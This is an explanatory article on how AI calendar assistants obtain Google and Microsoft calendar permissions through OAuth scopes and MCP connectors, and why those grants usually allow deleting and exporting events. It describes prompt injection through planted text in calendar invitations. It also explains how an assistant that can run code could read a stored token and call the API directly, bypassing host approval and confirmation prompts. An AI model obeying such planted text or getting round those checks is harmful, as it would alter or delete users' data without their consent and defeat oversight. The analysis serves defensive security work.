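# Overly broad permissions in AI calendar and productivity assistants: deletion, alteration and export

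## How an AI assistant gets access to a calendar

An AI calendar assistant is an application that uses a language model to read and change a person's calendar on request. Claude and ChatGPT both offer this. The assistant acts through a grant, which is a decision by the user or a company administrator to let it act on the account until the permission expires or someone revokes it. Most people make that decision once and forget it, and the grant usually covers far more than any one request needs. An assistant that can add an event can typically also change existing events, delete them or copy their contents elsewhere.

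When a user asks an AI assistant to "book a dentist appointment next Thursday afternoon", adding the entry to the calendar involves a consent screen, a pair of credentials, a piece of linking software, a list of possible actions and a check by the calendar provider. Google has documented all of these steps for Google Calendar, so it is the easiest case to follow.

### The grant and its tokens

The user gives the assistant access by connecting it to the calendar, often months before typing anything about a dentist. Google handles this with OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a person give one application access to an account at another company without handing over the password. The provider offers named permissions called scopes, such as "view and edit events on all your calendars". According to Google's *How user authorization works*, the application requests one or more scopes, Google signs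 the user in if necessary and displays a consent dialog, and the user approves each scope individually.

Google tells developers who connect an assistant to its Calendar server to register four scopes. Three give read-only access to the list of calendars, free and busy times, and events. The fourth, calendar.events, allows changes. According to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, creating an event requires either calendar.events or the broader calendar scope. Google's *Events* reference lists the same two scopes among those that allow deleting an event, so any token that can create events by this route can also delete them. OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ* shows that ChatGPT also requests calendar.events.

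Once the user agrees, Google issues tokens, which are credentials the application uses in place of a password. The application sends the access token with each request, and this token expires after about an hour. The refresh token lasts longer and is used only to get new access tokens without asking the user again. If users have to sign in every hour, the developer has usually failed to request a refresh token, and Google's troubleshooting advice is to request one.

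The one-hour limit therefore restricts what a thief can do with a stolen access token, but it does little to limit the grant. Refresh tokens can also stop working. Google, for example, expires them after seven days for most external applications still in testing, and cancels the oldest when one account passes 100 for the same application. These limits are unlikely to affect a user who connected a finished product in the spring and has used it since, so that user can ask for a dentist appointment in December without seeing another consent screen.

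### The connector and its tools

A connector is the software that links the assistant to the calendar. Many connectors now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling outside tools that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. In July 2026, the MCP project reported close to half a billion downloads a month for its main developer kits, though this figure does not measure the number of users (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Google opened its own MCP server for Calendar to developers as a public preview in May 2026, according to its *Agent tools and security updates for Workspace developers* (2026).

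In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the application that runs the assistant, such as Claude or ChatGPT, is called the host. The host starts a client for each outside service, and the client talks to that service's server. The MCP specification makes the host responsible for enforcing security policies and consent requirements, so enforcement depends largely on how each company builds its host.

What the server offers is a set of tools. A tool is one action the assistant can call, with a name, a description in plain language and a schema for its inputs. The client requests the list, and the host passes it to the model. Google's Calendar server has nine tools:

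- Reading and searching: list_calendars, list_events, get_event, search_events and suggest_time
- Changing: create_event, update_event, respond_to_event and delete_event

The dentist request needs only two tools, one to find a gap on Thursday and create_event to fill it. The other tools are still available to the model unless the host removes them.

Google runs this particular server itself. Often a third party runs the server instead, and that server holds its own token for the user's account. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, tested 119 servers that use OAuth and found this arrangement in 81 of them. They also located 7,973 live remote servers and found that 40.55% exposed their tools without authentication. That figure probably overstates the problem, since most of the open servers they sampled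 looked like tests or demonstrations. But one belonged to a real company, and anyone who could connect to it could query more than 5,000 customer records.

### The call and the check

The model acts on the calendar indirectly, by producing a structured message that names a tool and fills in its inputs. For a dentist appointment, the message would name create_event and give a title ("Dentist"), a start time (say, 2026-12-10T14:00:00) and an end time an hour later. Google requires only those three fields and uses the user's primary calendar by default.

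The user did not give an exact date, hour or length, so the model had to choose all three. On Saturday, December 5, "next Thursday" could mean the 10th or the 17th. The call also completes only part of the request, because it blocks out the time but does not book the appointment with the dental practice. The assistant would need another tool for that.

Before sending the call, the host may ask the user to approve this one action. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but it lets the host decide how to ask. The client then sends the call to the server with the access token attached, as the protocol's authorization rules require for every request. The server must reject a token that has expired or that Google issued for another service, and it should refuse a call that goes beyond the token's scopes. If the token passes these checks, the server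 creates the event and returns the details, and the model writes its reply to the user.

This check covers the token and its scopes, but not whether the user asked for the action. It could hardly cover that, because the user's sentence about the dentist stays in the host. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes it a design principle that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation. There is a good privacy reason for this, but it also means that a call to delete last year's appointments, sent with the same token, passes the same scope check as the call to add the dentist. For some sensitive actions, such as modifying shared events, Google's server asks the user to confirm first.

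### Three things called "permission"

When people say that an assistant "has permission" to do something to a calendar, they may mean that the token allows it, that the host shows the model a tool for it, or that the call runs without the user's approval. Different people control these settings in different places, and the settings can conflict.

Suppose the user has granted calendar.events. The company's administrator has removed delete_event from the model's tools, and the host lets the assistant read freely but asks before any change. The dentist request, along with two things the assistant might try if Thursday afternoon turns out to be full, then looks like this:

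| Call | Does the token allow it? | Does the model see the tool? | Does it run without asking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| list_events, to check Thursday afternoon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| create_event, to add the dentist | Yes | Yes | No |
| update_event, to move a clashing meeting | Yes | Yes | No |
| delete_event, to remove the clashing meeting | Yes | No | The model has no tool to call |

In the last row, the token permits more than the tool list does. Removing delete_event stops the model from deleting the meeting with that tool, whether by mistake or because someone tricked it. The token still permits deletion, so a faulty connector or a thief with a copy of the token could delete the meeting. The term "read-only" is therefore ambiguous. Anthropic lets administrators set each of a connector's write and delete tools to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", and describes a connector with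 those tools blocked as read-only. Such a connector may still hold a token that permits writing.

The model can also be shown tools that its token does not allow it to use. This happens if the user approves only the reading scopes at the consent screen and declines the editing one. MCP allows a server to shorten its tool list to match the token, but does not require it. Google shows the same tools regardless of the scopes and uses the scopes to determine whether each call is allowed. The sample request for the tool list in Google's *MCP Reference* carries no token. The model would see create_event, try to add the dentist appointment and be refused. MCP's rules then encourage the client to ask the user for wider access, so a second consent screen may appear in the middle of the request.

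Approval of individual actions is separate from access to the calendar. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, each action Claude takes needs the user's explicit approval by default. In Auto mode, actions can run without asking the user unless an automated check flags them or the organization requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. ChatGPT has a similar range of settings. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes settings that start at "Always ask", and *Connected apps on ChatGPT* adds "Allow all actions" for some apps, with a warning about elevated risk.

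Changing one of these settings does not change what the token permits at Google. Anthropic has had to explain this gap to users in the case of email, because Google's consent screen mentions sending messages, while Claude by default sends one only after the user approves it. Users who read only the consent screen will overestimate what the assistant does unprompted, and they will underestimate what the token permits if they read only the host's settings.

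### Why an assistant is not an ordinary scheduling app

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) states that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges necessary to complete the job. This rule, which they called least privilege, was mainly meant to limit the damage from an accident or error. By that standard, the dentist request requires only permission to view one afternoon and add one event, but the grant in the example covers events on all the user's calendars, past and future.

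Many ordinary scheduling apps hold a token as broad as an AI assistant's, and at worst, a bug or a stolen token could empty the calendar with either. But an ordinary app's behavior is easier to know in advance. Its developer has already written the code, so a reviewer can read it and find every circumstance in which the app deletes an event. The developer also knows when the app will need access. Google advises apps that save events to wait until the user presses the "Add to Calendar" button before requesting calendar access.

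MCP describes its tools as "model-controlled": the model selects them at run time based on the user's words and whatever else is in its context. This makes least privilege hard to apply, because nobody can specify every task the assistant will need to do when access is granted. A user who asks for help with a dentist appointment today might ask the assistant next week to clear out a year of recurring meetings, which requires permission to delete.

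Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe the same problem more generally. They argue that a conventional application ties authorization to something definite, such as a logged-in user or a particular transaction. With an agent, planning steps, retrieved documents and arguments written by the model may come between the request and the action. They conclude that systems should decide authorization at each tool call instead of relying on a broad credential from the start. They acknowledge that the underlying principles are decades old and that the new element is the combination of problems.

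The other difference is that an assistant reads text written by strangers and may act on it. To find a free slot on Thursday, it has to read the events already there, some of which may be invitations from outside. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in content the assistant reads, such as an invitation, and the assistant follows it as an instruction. This can happen because the model receives the user's request and the planted text through the same channel, as language, and has no fully reliable way to tell which one has the user's authority.

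An ordinary scheduling app only displays an event's description, but an AI assistant may also use it to decide which tool to call next. Anthropic's *Personal connectors* describes Claude as designed to treat what it reads as material to weigh, not as commands to follow, but this does not guarantee that it always will. Google warns that hidden instructions in an event could let an attacker modify, steal or delete the user's data, and advises against having an assistant process events from unverified sources. This advice is hard to follow because receiving invitations from other people is a major use of a calendar.

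## What a read-write calendar permission allows

The dentist example uses calendar.events, one of 20 scopes that Google lists for its calendar. Each scope has a one-line description, which is most of the information a user has at the consent screen. The description of calendar.events, "View and edit events on all your calendars", doesn't mention that the scope also permits deleting events.

Programs access a calendar through the Google Calendar API, which accepts requests such as inserting or deleting an event. Google's reference lists the scopes that authorize each request, and a token needs only one of those scopes to make it.

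### Google's scopes, operation by operation

The table below is based on those lists, with the calendars each scope reaches inferred from Google's descriptions. "Owned" means only calendars the user owns, and "App's own" means only calendars the app created.

| Scope | See free/busy times | Read details | Create events | Edit events | Delete events | Delete whole calendars | Change sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
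| calendar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| calendar.events | Indirectly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| calendar.events.owned | Indirectly, owned | Owned | Owned | Owned | Owned | No | No |
| calendar.app.created | Indirectly, app's own | App's own | App's own | App's own | App's own | App's own | No |
| calendar.readonly | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| calendar.events.freebusy | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
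| calendar.acls | No | No | No | No | No | No | Owned |

Google accepts the same four scopes for creating, editing and deleting events. The narrower scopes limit which calendars an app can delete events from, but all four allow deletion.

Google's *Freebusy* reference does not list calendar.events among the scopes that authorize a free/busy request, which returns only the start and end of each busy period. An app with calendar.events can still work out the busy times indirectly by reading the events themselves, so the omission does not keep that information from the app. The omission may explain why Google tells developers to register calendar.events.freebusy as well.

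An app that can read event details has access to more than titles and times. According to Google, an event can include the guests' email addresses and comments, links to attached files, and the password or PIN for a video call.

calendar.events also covers calendars that belong to other people, if the user can edit them. Suppose a secretary has editing rights over a director's calendar and connects an assistant through this scope. The assistant can now change and delete the director's events, though the director never saw a consent screen. With calendar.events.owned, the director's calendar would normally stay out of reach. There is some ambiguity here, because Google distinguishes a calendar's single "data owner" from other people with the "owner" role, and the scope's short description doesn't make clear which of them counts.

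An administrator can extend the same scopes to many accounts through domain-wide delegation, which lets a program act on behalf of a company's users without asking each of them to sign in. Google still limits the program to the scopes the administrator delegated, but the calendar.events scope then covers the events of everyone the program can impersonate.

#### What the descriptions leave out

Google's wording can make the narrower scope sound more dangerous than the broader one. Google describes calendar.events.owned as permission to "See, create, change, and delete events on Google calendars you own", but uses "view and edit" for calendar.events. A careful user who compared the two descriptions might well choose calendar.events, which permits the same actions on more calendars.

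The description of calendar.app.created mentions deleting events but not deleting calendars. But Google's *Calendars* reference lists the scope among those that allow deleting a secondary calendar, meaning any calendar other than the account's main one. This is a small omission, since the app created those calendars.

The calendar.calendars scope, which is not in the table, has a far more misleading description. It mentions changing the properties of calendars and creating secondary ones, but not clearing the primary calendar, which deletes every event on it in a single request. Google accepts only this scope and the full calendar scope for that request.

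An app with calendar.events can't send that request, but it can get much the same result by listing the events and deleting them one at a time. This takes longer but needs no further permission.

calendar.acls looks almost harmless in the table, since it permits neither reading nor changing an event. What it does permit is changing who else has access. Google accepts it for adding a sharing rule, and under Google's *Acl* reference such a rule can make another person an owner of the calendar, or open the calendar to anyone at all. Unless a company's settings prevented it, an app with only this scope could give a second account the access that the app itself lacks. Google sends notifications about sharing changes by default, but the app can turn them off.

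### Microsoft's calendar permissions

Microsoft gives apps access to Outlook calendars through Microsoft Graph, its common interface to Microsoft 365 data. Its three main calendar permissions are simpler than Google's:

| Permission | Read events | Create, edit and delete events |
|---|---|---|
| Calendars.ReadBasic | Yes, without properties such as the body and attachments | No |
| Calendars.Read | Yes | No |
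| Calendars.ReadWrite | Yes | Yes |

Microsoft's description of Calendars.ReadWrite does at least mention deletion. Calendars.ReadBasic is a useful middle level between free/busy times and full details because it lets an assistant tell a board meeting from a lunch without reading the notes attached to either. But an assistant that needs to add anything must have Calendars.ReadWrite, which also allows it to delete events.

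### Three narrower permissions a user might want

#### Create events but not delete them

No Google scope allows this. The nearest existing arrangement gives the app free/busy access and has it send invitations by email. *Free/Busy Calendar Access Mode* describes this arrangement at Cronofy, a company that connects other firms' software to calendars. Cronofy can see when the user is busy, but it can't read event details or write to the calendar. To add an event, it emails the user an invitation, which the user accepts. Any later changes also arrive by email.

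This would work quite well for the dentist request. The assistant would find a gap on Thursday and send an invitation, and the user would click to accept. However, the user has to click to accept every new event, and the assistant can't move a clashing meeting or find out what it is.

A create-only permission would have to block or heavily restrict editing of existing events, as well as deletion. If Google blocked only the delete request for apps that hold calendar.events, an app could still delete an event by setting its status field to "cancelled", which Google defines as deleted. The app could also overwrite the title, time and description until little of the original was left.

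#### Edit future events but not past ones

None of the 20 scopes depends on dates. With calendar.events, an app can change a meeting from 2019 as easily as one next week.

The closest scope is probably calendar.addons.current.event.write, which Google describes as permission to edit events the user opens in Google Calendar. It is for add-ons, small programs that run inside the calendar. An add-on with this scope can't edit an old event until the user opens it, but a user may well do that, for instance to check who attended a meeting. The scope also rules out most of what makes an assistant useful. For example, the add-on couldn't rearrange a week of meetings while the user was doing something else.

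calendar.app.created offers a different kind of protection. The app starts with a new, empty calendar, so everything the user recorded elsewhere is safe from it. But after a year of use, that calendar holds a year of past events, and the app can rewrite all of them.

A user could also protect old events without relying on scopes. A token gives an app no more access than the user has, so the user could keep those events on a second account's calendar that the first account can only view. Even an app with the full calendar scope couldn't then change them through the first account. Setting this up is awkward because moving an event to another calendar changes its organizer, according to Google's *Calendar API . events*, so copying is probably better for meetings with guests.

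#### Touch only events the app created

The calendar.app.created permission comes close, but it applies to whole calendars rather than individual events. The dentist appointment would go on a separate calendar created by the assistant. The user could still see it, but a colleague checking the user's main calendar would see Thursday afternoon as free.

The app can't see the main calendar either, so it would also need calendar.events.freebusy to avoid double-booking. Together, these two scopes would be enough for the dentist request without letting the assistant read or delete anything the user had entered. The assistant again couldn't move a clashing meeting.

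It is less clear how easily developers can use this combination. In *Scope issue Calendar API*, a post on Google's cloud community forum, a developer describes trying a very similar combination of calendar.app.created, a free/busy scope and a scope for listing calendars. Listing the calendars failed with an "insufficient permission" error. One forum post is weak evidence, and the developer may have made a mistake.

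Google's own Calendar MCP server doesn't accept the narrower scopes calendar.app.created and calendar.events.owned for its list_events or create_event tools, although the ordinary API accepts both for creating, editing and deleting events. For list_events, the server accepts calendar, calendar.events and their read-only versions. A developer who wants the narrower scopes therefore has to build a connector on the ordinary API.

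### The nine tools

Anthropic's *Google Calendar* page lists all nine tools of Google's Calendar server for Claude, including delete_event, but the page's summary of what Claude can do mentions only creating and updating events.

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| list_calendars | Lists the user's calendars |
| list_events | Returns the events on one calendar, by default for the next seven days |
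| search_events | Searches the primary calendar by keyword or topic |
| get_event | Returns a single event |
| suggest_time | Suggests times for a meeting |
| create_event | Adds an event, with guests, attachments and repeats if needed |
| update_event | Changes an event's title, time, place, description, guests or attachments, among other things |
| respond_to_event | Accepts, tentatively accepts or declines an invitation |
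| delete_event | Deletes an event |

list_events covers seven days by default, but the model can set any start and end date and retrieve up to 250 events per page. Google instructs the model to set a start date only when the user has asked for a specific period. The server can't check whether the user has asked, so the rule depends entirely on the model following it.

update_event has no date limit either. It needs only an event's ID, and Google provides no setting that would confine it to future events or to events the assistant created. It is narrower than the ordinary edit request in one respect, which is that its inputs don't include the status field. The model can't use this tool to cancel an event by editing it, though it can still replace the title and description.

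The tools also divide tasks in ways a user might not expect. In an older version of Google's tool list, the model is told to use delete_event to delete an event and respond_to_event to cancel or decline one, with "cancel my next meeting" as an example for respond_to_event. An organizer who says "cancel it" probably wants the meeting removed from everyone's calendar, while a guest probably wants to decline. The model has to work out which the user means, and the token permits both.

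### When the token allows more than the tools

None of the nine tools can share, delete or clear a calendar. A calendar.events token doesn't permit those actions either, but the server also accepts tokens with the full calendar scope, which permits all three. A connector with the broader token would show the model the same nine tools, so an administrator who reviewed only the tool list couldn't tell which token a connector had.

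A host can also change which tools the model has by switching between the two addresses of Google's server, but the token's permissions stay the same. The main address offers every tool and can request user confirmation for sensitive actions. The other, for hosts that can't display those requests, offers only the tools and results that work without them under Google's default policy.

The gap between what a product does and what its access token allows is older than AI assistants. Cronofy has had to explain to customers why Google's consent screen mentions permanently deleting calendars. Its software needs the full calendar scope for some operations, such as creating calendars and setting the web address attached to an event, and that scope also allows deleting calendars. Cronofy says it has no code that can delete a calendar.

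The booking company Timekit gives a similar explanation. Its system refuses any customer's request to delete a calendar that Timekit didn't create. But Timekit acknowledges that what it lets customers do differs from what it could do itself, and it asks users to rely on its privacy policy for the latter.

These are reasonable answers from companies that write all the code that uses their tokens. They are also promises about software, and Google doesn't enforce them. If a bug, a dishonest employee or a thief sends a request directly to the ordinary API, the connector's list of tools doesn't restrict that request.

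An AI assistant that sent a delete request directly to Google's Calendar API would bypass the host's approval settings, which apply to tool calls, and the confirmation prompts for sensitive actions, which come from Google's MCP server. The request needs only a calendar ID and an event ID, and it returns an empty response if it succeeds. The app can also choose whether Google notifies all guests, only those who don't use Google Calendar, or none.

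Normally the model can't send this kind of request, because the client attaches the token and the model has no access to it. But if the assistant can also run code on a computer where the token is stored, it could read the token and write the missing tool itself.

The tool list can also grow. Anthropic warns that it doesn't control which tools developers offer and can't verify that those tools won't change. A developer can add a tool for something the token already permits without sending the user back to Google's consent screen. A connector could therefore offer only event creation in December and add delete_event in January, under permission the user granted the previous spring.

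## Why broad permissions are the usual default

Most users never choose between the scopes described above. Someone else has already chosen for them, such as whoever wrote the setup guide, the company that runs the connector or an administrator at work. That choice usually grants more access than the user's requests need, though not always the broadest available.

### What counts as a default

The word "default" can refer to three different settings:

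- **A recommended list:** the scopes a setup guide tells developers to register.
- **A connector's standard request:** the scopes a shared connector requests from every user unless someone overrides them.
- **An administrator's initial setting:** what apps or agents in an organization may request before the administrator changes anything.

An administrator's setting limits the access an app can have but does not by itself grant any. The other two largely determine what appears on the consent screen.

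Nylas, a company that gives developers one interface to many calendar and email providers, separates the scopes an app may use from those it requests by default. The developer registers with Google every scope the app might ever use, then sets a default list for the connector, and can override that list for a single user. Nylas itself adds only the scopes that identify the user, so if the developer sets no list, a shared connector can identify its users but can't access their calendars.

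### Are defaults the broadest available?

| Default | Kind | Calendar access | Broadest available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's general MCP guide | Recommended list | Three read-only scopes | No |
| Google's Calendar MCP guide | Recommended list | The same three, plus calendar.events | No |
| Nylas, with no scopes set | Connector | None | No |
| Cronofy's read-write connection | Connector | The full calendar scope | Yes |
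| Google's work agents | Administrator's setting | May request all Google data | Yes |

Google's general setup guide and its Calendar guide don't recommend the full calendar scope, which gives the broadest access. In November 2026, the general guide listed only read-only scopes for Calendar, so a developer who followed it would get a connector that couldn't add events. This may have been an oversight, because the same guide mentions scheduling meetings as something an agent can do and recommends scopes that permit changes for Docs, Sheets and Slides. As of December, the Calendar guide solves this by adding the calendar.events scope.

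The default is much broader for Google's work agents, which are AI agents that run inside Google Workspace, Google's suite for organizations. They can request access to all Google data unless an administrator restricts them. The administrator can set an individual agent to "Trusted", which covers every Workspace service; "Specific Google data", which covers only the scopes the administrator names; or "Blocked". But the default for all agents can only be trusted or blocked, so an administrator who wants every agent to start with read-only calendar access would have to block them all and then change each one by hand.

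Outside apps can also end up with a high limit on the access they may request. If a company's Google settings block Claude's connectors, Anthropic advises the administrator to set Claude as "Trusted". Google describes access levels for agents as similar to those for apps, so this setting probably allows Claude to request any scope, even if the staff only want help with their calendars. It doesn't add permissions to anyone's token, since each user still has to grant particular scopes.

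Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026) report in *Lost in Permissions* that Microsoft changed its security baseline in mid-2025 to require administrator approval for third-party apps by default. Previously, users could install these apps themselves unless their organization opted out. The change does not limit how much access an app can be given, so an administrator can still approve one that edits every calendar in the company.

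It can also be hard to find out what the default permissions are. In early December 2026, Anthropic's documentation described its Google Calendar connector as read-only, but Anthropic's help page said Claude could create, update and delete events. The help page is probably right, since Anthropic's own list of the connector's tools includes delete_event. An administrator who relied on the documentation would have given Claude permission to change and delete events without realizing it.

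### How often apps request more than they need

#### Google apps

*OAuthHub* (Li, Tian and Jin, 2026) compared the access 62 apps requested with the access they needed. Most of the apps came from Google's Workspace Marketplace. The researchers installed each app, recorded its requests and inferred its needs from its description. Two of them labeled the apps independently and resolved their disagreements. They concluded that 50 of the 62 apps (81%) requested more access than their tasks required.

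Two of their examples involve calendars:

| App | What it needed | What it requested |
|---|---|---|
| Doodle, which finds meeting times | Times when the user is free; creating events | Seeing and downloading every calendar the user can access; viewing and editing events on all of them |
| Zoom, for video calls | Titles, times and video links of events; creating events; seeing or adding contacts | Viewing, editing and deleting events on all calendars; deleting whole calendars; permanently deleting contacts |

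Doodle's editing permission also covers deletion, although the app needed neither.

An app may have features that its description leaves out, so some of these requests could be more reasonable than they look. To check, the researchers examined 11 randomly chosen apps more closely. Three had public source code, which confirmed the labels. Canvas, a teaching platform, requested full control of a user's Google Drive but only read files, so that students could attach them to assignments. The check was weaker for the other eight because the researchers couldn't see what happened on the companies' servers. They did see Doodle's website receive event titles and descriptions and then display only blocks of available time.

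The 81% figure comes from ordinary apps and may not apply to AI assistants that handle open-ended requests, because broad access is easier to justify for them than for Doodle.

#### Microsoft 365 apps

Longo and colleagues studied a larger set of apps with a less direct method. They found 8,232 add-ins in Microsoft's marketplace in September 2025, but no single catalogue listed both an app's description and its permissions. So they combined data from several stores, installed apps automatically in a test organization and obtained records from their own university, which has more than 35,000 users on Microsoft 365. This gave them descriptions and permissions for 1,069 apps, each of which requested between 1 and 32 permissions.

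The researchers then used software to sort the apps into 24 topics based on their descriptions and ran three algorithms to find apps whose permissions were unusual for their topic. All three algorithms flagged the same 139 apps, or 13%.

The 13% figure is not an estimate of how many apps request too much, because an unusual app may request too little or use a narrow permission that few others have adopted. If most apps in a topic request too much, none of them will stand out. For instance, the descriptions of HubSpot and Applauz present them as notification tools, yet both requested access to read Teams conversations. They ranked among the least unusual apps because many other notification apps did the same.

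The researchers also inspected eight of the flagged apps by hand. They report that six had permissions that seemed excessive or hard to justify, but their descriptions of the individual apps include only four that clearly seem to request too much. One app requests too little, and the researchers treat the permissions of the other three as broadly appropriate.

One of the four is Vacation Tracker, which manages paid time off. It holds Calendars.ReadWrite for the whole organization, so it can change or delete events on every employee's calendar. Some write access makes sense for an app that records absences, but it is harder to see why it would need the permission it also requested to change everyone's mailbox settings.

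### The causes

For calendars, the most important cause is probably that providers offer too few scopes, because this limits even developers who want less access. The other causes help explain why developers don't use the narrower scopes that are available.

#### Coarse scopes

Doodle couldn't have requested exactly what it needed, because Google has no create-only scope. Swapping its reading permission for free/busy access would have achieved little, because the scope that lets it create events also lets it read them.

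Li and colleagues suggest that providers don't add more scopes because apps' needs vary so much that a complete catalogue would be hard for a provider to build and for developers to learn. Providers also have to keep existing apps working whenever they change their systems.

A finer catalogue of permissions doesn't guarantee narrower requests. Longo and colleagues counted more than 300 distinct permissions among Microsoft 365 apps, yet found that monday.com, a project management tool, requested permission to change how every user in an organization signs in. A shortage of scopes can't explain that request, but it is a more plausible explanation for calendar permissions, where Microsoft has the same gap as Google.

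Developers can also work around a coarse catalogue of permissions. Li and colleagues built OAuthHub, a program that runs on the user's own phone or computer and sits between Google and the app. The developer declares what data the app needs and when. OAuthHub fetches data from Google, removes whatever the developer did not declare and passes on the rest. It can also restrict changes, for instance by letting an app update documents but not delete them.

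The researchers tested OAuthHub with 18 computer science students, who wrote short programs with it and with the ordinary interfaces. The students took an average of 9.1 minutes per task with OAuthHub and 18.0 without it. In a test on the researchers' own data, the students' programs for Zoom filtered out 97% of calendar events. These results suggest that narrower access needn't mean more work for developers, although the tasks were small.

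OAuthHub has its own drawbacks. It added an average delay of about 0.2 seconds on a computer and 0.85 seconds on a phone. Users have to install it, and each app's developer has to support it. OAuthHub also still holds broad access tokens from Google, but on the user's device instead of the app company's servers. This is an improvement only if the device is secure, which the researchers assume.

#### Tasks that nobody knows in advance

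When a user grants access, nobody can list every task the assistant will face. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, regard this unpredictability as part of what makes agents useful, since people expect an agent to try another approach when the first one fails. All three work at companies in the security or MCP business, but the point is hard to dispute. If a developer requested only enough access to add a dentist appointment, the assistant would have to stop when it found a clashing meeting.

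However, uncertainty about future tasks is a reason to request permissions as the need arises, rather than all at the start. Of the 62 apps Li and colleagues examined, seven needed data once, at installation, and 36 needed it when the user did something. In both cases the user is present and could respond to a request. The other 19 needed data on a schedule.

The researchers then examined 218 apps from four marketplaces and found only six that needed access at unpredictable times, typically because someone other than the user had done something, such as changing shared code.

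The dentist request resembles the 36 apps, because the user has just typed it. But some assistants would be more like the six exceptions. If an assistant rearranges the day whenever a colleague sends an invitation, the user may be asleep when it needs another scope. The case for granting broad access in advance is stronger in that situation, though the assistant could also wait until morning to ask.

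#### The cost of asking again

Requesting a new scope usually means showing the user another consent screen. The Model Context Protocol specification warns that if a server requests missing scopes one at a time, a single operation can require several rounds of authorization. The protocol's security guidance recommends that servers request related scopes together and permits them to include scopes the client may need soon.

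The same guidance lists "bundling unrelated privileges to preempt future prompts" as a common mistake. Developers have to decide for themselves which privileges are related. Most would probably group creating, editing and deleting events together, as Google does.

Another drawback of broad requests is that some users refuse them. Li and colleagues surveyed 100 people in the United States about connecting three apps to a Google account. For each app, participants saw, at random, either the ordinary Google request or a narrower one through OAuthHub, and rated how likely they were to grant it.

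When Zoom asked to use Google Calendar, 42.5% of those who saw the ordinary version of the request said they were unlikely to agree, compared with 12.0% for the narrower version, a 72% reduction. The reduction was 56% for Uber, which asked to read email for flight details, and 78% for Notability, a note-taking app that backs up files to Google Drive.

These results give developers a commercial reason to request less, but that reason is probably weaker than they suggest. Respondents were only saying what they would do, and they may click through a real consent screen when they want to use the product. The OAuthHub screens also explained how the filtering worked and showed the data that the app would receive, so better explanations may account for part of the difference. The survey measured reactions to a single request per app, so it doesn't show whether users would prefer one broad request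 to four narrow ones over several months.

Provider review may also encourage developers to ask for all their permissions at once. According to Nylas, Google verifies an app against the full list of scopes registered for it, and an app that uses sensitive or restricted scopes may also need a separate security assessment. A developer who plans to add event deletion next year might register the scope now to avoid a second review.

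But the prospect of a review also gives developers a reason to leave out scopes they can do without, and it is unclear which effect is larger. Developers can also register a scope early without requesting it from every user, as the Nylas layers show. Review can't explain broad access in personal projects, because Google's quick setup for connecting an AI application to one's own account requires no app verification.

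#### Shared clients with a fixed list

Before an app can request access from Google, someone has to register it as an OAuth client, which is the app's identity with Google. Connector companies save their customers this work by offering OAuth clients they have already registered, but customers may then have to accept the connector company's list of scopes.

Pipedream, which handles connections to outside services for other companies' apps, provides one example of a developer trying to request less access and not finding a way to do it. In a May 2026 issue on Pipedream's GitHub page, the developer wanted users to grant only calendar.readonly, but the standard set of permissions for Pipedream's official Google Calendar app included calendar.events. The developer asked how to request only part of the set, or whether one project could use Pipedream's client for some users and a custom read-only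 client for others. The issue is now closed and has no comments, so it is unclear whether Pipedream solved the problem.

When an administrator installs Cronofy's read-write version for an organization from Google's marketplace, individual employees don't pick the scopes for their own calendars. The installation itself grants the full calendar scope, according to Cronofy. It also grants permission to manage meeting rooms and other shared resources.

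Shared clients can offer narrower access. Nylas lets developers change the list of permissions for a single user. Cronofy has a free/busy version for individuals and organizations, and administrators can limit which employees' calendars it reaches. But Cronofy says the read-write version provides "the most seamless experience", because it can create events directly and add Google Meet links. Customers who want the least trouble will probably choose that version.

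Small conveniences can also lead developers to request broad permissions. Programs that use Nylas can refer to a user's main Google calendar as "primary" instead of looking up its ID. Nylas requires the full calendar scope for this shortcut, which gives the program permission to delete whole calendars, although the calendar.events scope is otherwise enough for working with events.

#### The MCP fallback rule

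MCP clients have to work with servers for calendars, databases, design tools and much else, so they often can't tell which scopes a task needs. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out what a client should do when it first connects:

1. If the server names the required scopes when it turns away the client's first request, the client should request those.
2. If the server names none, the client should request every scope in the server's published list, called scopes_supported.
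3. If there is no such list, the client should leave the scopes out of its request.

The Model Context Protocol specification has included this rule since at least November 2025, and the July 2026 version keeps it. The earlier version justified the rule by arguing that general-purpose clients don't know enough to choose between scopes, and that requesting all of them lets the user and the authorization server decide during consent.

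A server's published list of scopes is supposed to contain only the minimum for basic functions, and clients request further scopes when an operation needs them. Clients following MCP are therefore not meant to request every permission a provider has. If a calendar server listed only free/busy access, a client using the fallback would request only that.

Model Context Protocol's security guidance says server developers commonly make the mistake of publishing every available permission. According to the guidance, the client then requests all of them, and an attacker who steals the token can use them all. Safety therefore depends on what the server lists, and the specification recommends a short list but does not enforce one.

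The argument for letting users decide is also weaker than it seems for calendars, because users can learn little about deletion from Google's scope descriptions.

An assistant that starts with narrow permissions may also gain broader ones over time. When an operation needs another scope, the Model Context Protocol directs the client to request it along with all the scopes it requested before, so that the user doesn't lose access that other tasks rely on. The procedure doesn't remove the added scope when the task ends. An assistant that began with free/busy access in the spring could still have calendar.events in December because the user once asked it to move a meeting.

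## How an assistant comes to misuse a permission it holds

An assistant with the calendar.events permission can delete events, but it may never delete one it shouldn't. To do so, it has to send a deletion request, which Google's check of the token won't block. The assistant might send that request by mistake, or because an outsider planted an instruction in something it read. It might also do what the user asked but use a more powerful tool than the task needs.

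The evidence comes from one well-known accident with email, a set of attacks on Google's assistant and two laboratory studies with simulated tools. Only the attacks involved a real calendar.

### A mistake: Summer Yue's inbox

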